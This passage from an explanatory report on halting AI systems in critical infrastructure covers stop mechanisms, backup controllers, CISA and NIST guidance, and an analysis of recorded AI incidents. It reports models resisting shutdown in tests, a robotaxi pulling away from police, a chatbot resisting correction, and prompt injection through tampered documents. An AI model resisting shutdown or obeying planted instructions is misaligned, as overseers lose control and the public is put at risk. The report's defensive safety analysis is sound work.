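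A stop at any of these places can also be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues give the examples of blocking one network address or many, and disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. A narrow block may be enough to stop a customer who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its owner's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and more coordination among the companies that control those measures.

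Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every place where an agent can be halted, because a halt in one place may leave activity running in another. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports this proposal. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A victim can block an intrusion, but someone else may have to stop the agents behind it. The duty would be demanding for a small operator, which controls only some of the places and would depend on its suppliers for the others.

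Stopping an agent does not undo its mistakes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical assistant that helps a grid company diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts the advice. Other software then reuses the same false information, so switching off the assistant would not correct the protection settings or maintenance priorities it had already influenced.

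Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment." The operator limits what the agent may do, makes it work through controlled tools, isolates it from other systems, keeps a way to reverse its changes, and has a person approve the risky ones. This leaves staff with less to find and undo after a halt.

Another option is a gate that checks each action before it takes effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes one for changes that agents make to cloud systems and compares it with the simplex architecture. The gate can reliably block a change that has not passed its checks, but the judgement about whether the change is sensible remains probabilistic.

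### Authenticating and enforcing a stop

Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, because the steps halt at once. A forged command to stop a water system's AI could do more harm, particularly if the attacker has already disabled the backup. The program that receives the command must therefore verify who sent it, for instance with a cryptographic signature that only authorised staff can produce. It cannot rely on a displayed name, as the agent that gave up its privileges to a stranger did.

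Strict checks on who can shut down an AI can also block a legitimate shutdown. For example, a supervisor may have left her security card at home on the night the AI starts to drain a reservoir. The utility could put a physical switch in the control room, where the locked door already limits who can reach it. It could also let anyone on shift hand control to a well-tested backup, since a mistake would lose only some electricity, and allow only a few people to cut the whole network connection.

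Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which is one reason to enforce a stop outside the model. Another is that even a model that doesn't resist can misread an instruction, or obey a false one that an attacker has planted in a document it reads (prompt injection). The model's account must not have permission to change the software that enforces a stop or the list of people who may order one.

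A stop command may not arrive if the connection breaks, so the utility can make the controller request fresh permission every minute and return control to the backup if none comes. Chemical plants apply the same principle to feed valves that close when they lose power. However, a brief network fault will also take a working controller out of service, so this arrangement makes sense only if the backup is good enough to use often.

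### Guidance from CISA and NIST

Two sets of voluntary, American-led guidance recommend much of this design. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to ensure that any process run with AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also recommend that operators set thresholds for when to stop using the AI, such as a drop in its performance, and include the steps for bypassing or replacing it in their existing safety and emergency procedures. The tank's 8.9 m mark would be one of those thresholds. The agencies urge particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

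They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. On this advice, the utility's maintenance agent could still order parts but should have no part in deciding whether a pump is safe to restart.

The guidance also recommends two measures that make an AI easier to remove. First, operators should preferably send data out of the industrial network to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent way in. If the AI only returns advice to a separate office computer, staff can stop using it without touching the pumps. An AI that has to send new settings every five minutes, however, needs at least a narrow, controlled way in. Second, the agencies want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. After a halt, staff could then find and cancel the AI's commands without cancelling a colleague's.

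NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's framework for managing AI risks, calls for organisations to have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use (MANAGE 2.4). "Supersede" here means bypass. Related provisions call for procedures to retire AI systems safely and for organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI.

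The playbook that accompanies the framework is more specific. NIST suggests that organisations:

- review their plans for backup systems regularly;
- set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating the AI;
- work out how doing so would affect the systems that feed it and those that depend on it;
- preserve evidence and investigate the cause;
- decide what the AI must satisfy before it returns to service.

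The last item covers the return to service, which the EU AI Act leaves open. The suggestions could carry a little legal weight in Montana, where operators must consider such guidance but need not follow it.

NIST has begun a version for critical infrastructure. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that this version would address fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, which means losing functions gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. One example in the note is an autonomous vehicle with a deterministic fail-safe controller, a backup that always responds to the same situation in the same way. The note describes plans and asks for suggestions, so it contains no handover times or test requirements yet.

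NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, a web page updated on 30 September, invites comments on a draft framework for evaluating AI but mentions no draft for infrastructure. When one appears, its title may be unfamiliar, because an executive order of 29 September directs the agency to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications.

Neither agency prescribes a number for any threshold, which is reasonable because a tank and a power grid need very different ones. But an operator could therefore write down a threshold that nobody has calculated, such as a round 9 m for the tank, which would be 10 cm too high.

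### False stops, second controllers and lost savings

A cautious monitor will sometimes remove an AI that was doing nothing wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract staff, and they advise operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real problems. Suppose the tank's monitor checks the level once a minute and triggers one needless handover per 100,000 checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the utility would have about five needless handovers a year. If the AI endangers the tank once every two years, roughly nine out of ten handovers will be needless.

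How much this matters depends on the backup. With float switches, a false handover means a few hours of more expensive pumping. If the backup is a crew that has to drive out at night, five wasted trips a year may persuade a manager to disable the monitor, much as staff at one Equinor facility overrode automatic shutdowns to keep production going.

The utility can reduce false handovers by making the monitor wait for a second reading, but each minute of waiting lowers the handover level by 0.2 m. It can also help the AI avoid situations that require a handover. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the learned one so that the safe controller has to take over less often.

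The second controller costs money even if the utility never uses it. Somebody has to design it, work out which states it can recover from, and repeat that work whenever the utility replaces a pump or a valve. Testing it on a live network is also difficult. Thapa and colleagues observe that research on AI security often assumes controlled test environments, whereas infrastructure operators must keep the service running and have few opportunities to test. Using several backups, as Jäger and colleagues propose, would give the AI more freedom but require more of this work.

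An automatic backup can recover some of its cost by letting the AI store more at night, when electricity is cheap. With the backup, the AI can fill the tank to 8.9 m. With only a crew that takes half an hour to respond, it has to stop at 3.5 m, which stores about 39 per cent as much. Even with the automatic backup, the top 1.1 m of the tank has to stay empty so that the AI can be taken out of service, just as Google accepted a narrower operating range for the same reason.

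The case for a second controller is weaker when stopping the AI does little harm. A utility that uses AI only to draft its annual maintenance budget can switch it off and wait. The case is strongest where the AI sends commands every few minutes and the service cannot pause, but a simple backup may also be hardest to build there. On a power grid, for example, local rules in thousands of batteries may balance supply and demand less economically than one AI with data from all of them.

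Timing also affects the cost of a backup. When the water utility bought its AI, the old control program was already running the pumps and the staff knew how it behaved. Keeping it would have meant paying for maintenance, some spare parts and a regular test. After scrapping the old equipment, the utility would have to commission a new backup and find out from scratch which situations it could handle.

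## What stopped AI systems in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez studied 1,213 recorded incidents and found that in 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the AI system before the harm was complete. Of the other 241, only 32 were stopped by built-in technical mechanisms. Most of the incidents involve false information, fraud or biased software, so the breakdown by type of system is more useful to an infrastructure operator than the overall rate.

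### How Perez coded the incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public catalogue of reports of harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He developed his categories from 80 incidents and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model received the database's summary and up to eight reports per incident, but not the other's answers.

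The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. The models' classifications matched for 91 per cent of incidents on the AI's role, 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and 60 per cent on feasibility.

Perez settled some disagreements himself, including those about autonomous systems and physical harm, and settled others by rules he had fixed in advance. Where no rule applied, he chose the answer that weakened his own argument, so a disputed stop counted as a stop. The opposite choice would raise the share of unstopped incidents to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 82.6 per cent, so the result does not depend much on how he settled the disputes.

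The 80 per cent figure depends more on what counts as a stop. Perez did not count an apology, a later software fix, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car killed a pedestrian. Both organisations withdrew their machines after an accident, and it is hard to see why only Uber's decision qualifies. Counting more withdrawals like the mall's as stops would lower the figure.

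### Who or what stopped the systems

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical mechanism inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

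The stop most relevant to infrastructure is probably the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The US aviation regulator acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and allowed aircraft already in the air to land. It lifted the ban only after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. The regulator could ground the whole fleet because airlines had other aircraft and passengers could wait. A water regulator would find it harder to withdraw every pump controller of one type.

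### Unused stops and missing stops

Of the 972 incidents in which the AI system was not stopped, Perez found that 340 had an available stop that nobody used and 632 had none. In 506 of the 632, a technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use. In the other 126, someone would have had to build a means of stopping the system. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

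COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is one example of a legal gap. It stayed in use for years despite evidence of errors and racial bias, because no institution was set up to review and withdraw it. The technical gaps are illustrated by a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky. No system at the time could have recognised the danger soon enough.

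Legal authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of the gaps involving economic harm, 90 per cent for societal harm and 83 per cent for informational harm. For physical harm, legal authority was missing in 20 per cent of the gaps and the technical means in the other 80 per cent.

The pattern also changes with autonomy. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. The definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots but not automatic emergency brakes. The water utility's AI would probably qualify. The table's counts of stopped incidents were calculated from Perez's percentages, and the unused stops were found by subtraction.

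| | Non-agentic systems | Systems that assist a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Available stop unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technical means missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

For agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 of the 35 gaps. In those cases, a new law giving someone the authority to halt the system would have accomplished little unless it also required someone to build a way to halt it. This supports the engineering approach of the previous two sections, in which the operator installs a stop and a backup before relying on the AI.

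The table also shows that 47 of the unstopped agentic incidents had an available stop and 35 did not. In more than half of these cases, people or organisations could have stopped the system but did not. Installing a good shutdown mechanism therefore solves only part of the problem.

Agentic systems were nevertheless the most likely to be stopped. Perez does not know whether people are warier of autonomous machines or those machines are more dangerous. The classification by autonomy was also among the least reliable in the study, so the increase from 18 to 32 per cent should be treated with some caution.

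Shutdown resistance was rare. Perez found two examples. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct its political outbursts. But the database contains few agentic systems, so it provides little evidence about how often more capable agents would resist.

### What a legal gap means for an operator

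Perez's 506 legal gaps include cases in which nobody outside an organisation could force it to stop using a system, so the count does not show that operators usually lack permission to switch off their own systems. A county that used COMPAS could presumably have stopped consulting it.

An unused stop can be hard to distinguish from a missing one. If a company can shut down its own system but has no legal duty to do so, the stop could be classed as available, or as missing because nobody can require the company to use it. In 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents, one model classed the stop as unused and the other classed it as missing. Perez classed the stop as available when no other rule applied, so the number of unused stops may be too high.

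### Deepfakes and coding errors

The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. He counted all such cases as legal gaps because, in his view, what was mainly missing was a duty to remove the material. But platforms also lack reliable technology for screening it before publication, so a reader could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

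Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting all 249 as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share from 80 to 41 per cent. In his own test, Perez reclassifies only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and the share falls to 77 or 68 per cent, depending on which category they move to. Neither test would change the result much for agentic systems, where only five gaps were classified as legal.

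Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and corrected five. He had chosen harder and more serious cases, so the error rate across the whole study is probably lower than one in five. The models' agreement still isn't proof, because the corrections show that two models from different companies can make the same mistake.

Of the 51 technical gaps for physical harm, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Among the 30 technical gaps for agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. These figures describe machines on roads and in public places much better than they describe controllers in power stations or waterworks.

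### Stops that nobody reports

If an AI raises the pressure in a water main and a safety system trips the pump, customers notice nothing and no journalist writes about it. The database therefore misses many of the stops that work best. It does accept near harms but does not label them consistently, so Perez could not count them separately.

Selective press coverage could greatly exaggerate how often AI systems go unstopped. Suppose AI systems in control rooms go dangerously wrong 100 times, and staff stop 60 of them before anyone suffers harm. If the press reports nine in ten of the harmful cases but only one in twenty of the others, a database built from those reports will contain 36 unstopped incidents and three stopped ones. In the database, 92 per cent of incidents will be unstopped, compared with 40 per cent in reality.

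Aviation has a much fuller record because the law requires reports of many events that harm nobody. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) counts more than 62,000 reported occurrences in one year. Of these, 232 (0.4 per cent) were accidents or serious incidents. A researcher who saw only those 232 would learn very little about how often aviation's safeguards work.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an AI incident enters a public database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to vocal people passes these steps most easily. If an AI slowly wore out a grid company's transformers, the damage might go undetected. The framework lists harm in regulated sectors as more likely to be included, which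 should improve coverage of power and water incidents. But *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that voluntary, general-purpose databases lead to underreporting in critical infrastructure.

Operators and developers hold better records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot study data that stays internal. New reporting laws may not change this much. Perez notes that the European Union, California and New York require companies to report certain incidents to officials, but none requires the reports to be published.

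### Other collections of incidents

No other dataset provides a direct check on the 80 per cent figure, and a different database might contain a different mix of cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title across the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both. The sample is small, but it suggests that Perez's source misses many agent failures that others have recorded.

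*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) is the closest comparison for agents. It audits 22 incidents, and 13 of the reports state that the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help.

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents and found that the most common response was a public statement by the party responsible, in 51 per cent of cases. In many of them it was the only public response. These findings are broadly consistent with Perez's results, but they do not confirm his rate, because a company can make a statement and also switch off its system.

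*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned a harmful algorithm. The owner usually decided to stop after a campaign in which people discovered and diagnosed the harm, publicised it and negotiated with the owner. That process may work for biased software that stays in use for years, but it is far too slow when a reservoir will be empty in nine hours.

How researchers collect cases can also determine the result. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, including research demonstrations and security disclosures. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 per cent involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects what they collected, not the risk of using agents. The same warning applies to the share of incidents that nobody stopped.

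### Why pilots rarely go around

Aviation provides better evidence that people may not stop something even when they can and the rules require it. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is still too fast, off its flight path or not correctly set up to land by a certain height. The pilot should then normally go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

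Unstable approaches make up 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches. In 10,000 approaches, pilots should go around about 350 to 400 times, but they do so only 10 to 12 times. Other estimates are similar. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites Airbus and US government studies that found 2 to 3 per cent, while the trade publication AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives 3 to 5 per cent.

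Blajev and Curtis used surveys of 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers to find out why. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers knew little about the problem and did little about it. The sample of managers was small and may not be representative, since most who opened the survey did not finish it.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that existing guidelines may call for go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. People will probably lose respect for a stop rule they consider excessive.

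But the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026) says a continued unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard landing or a tail strike. Most of these landings still end without incident, which crews can mistake for evidence that they had enough margin. A water supervisor who leaves the AI running below the handover level and then sees the reservoir recover could make the same mistake.

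The 3 per cent figure does not carry over to AI, because a pilot has seconds to decide and is close to finishing the task, while a water crew may have hours. The remedies are easier to transfer. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the most effective measure, and they want managers to set compliance targets and follow up every ignored rule without punishing the crew. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says a captain who continues should have in mind a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous. A utility could require anyone who keeps the AI running past its threshold to name the harm that stopping would cause.

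Public reminders may help too. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. The button had been there both times, but one rescue is not enough to prove that the campaign worked.
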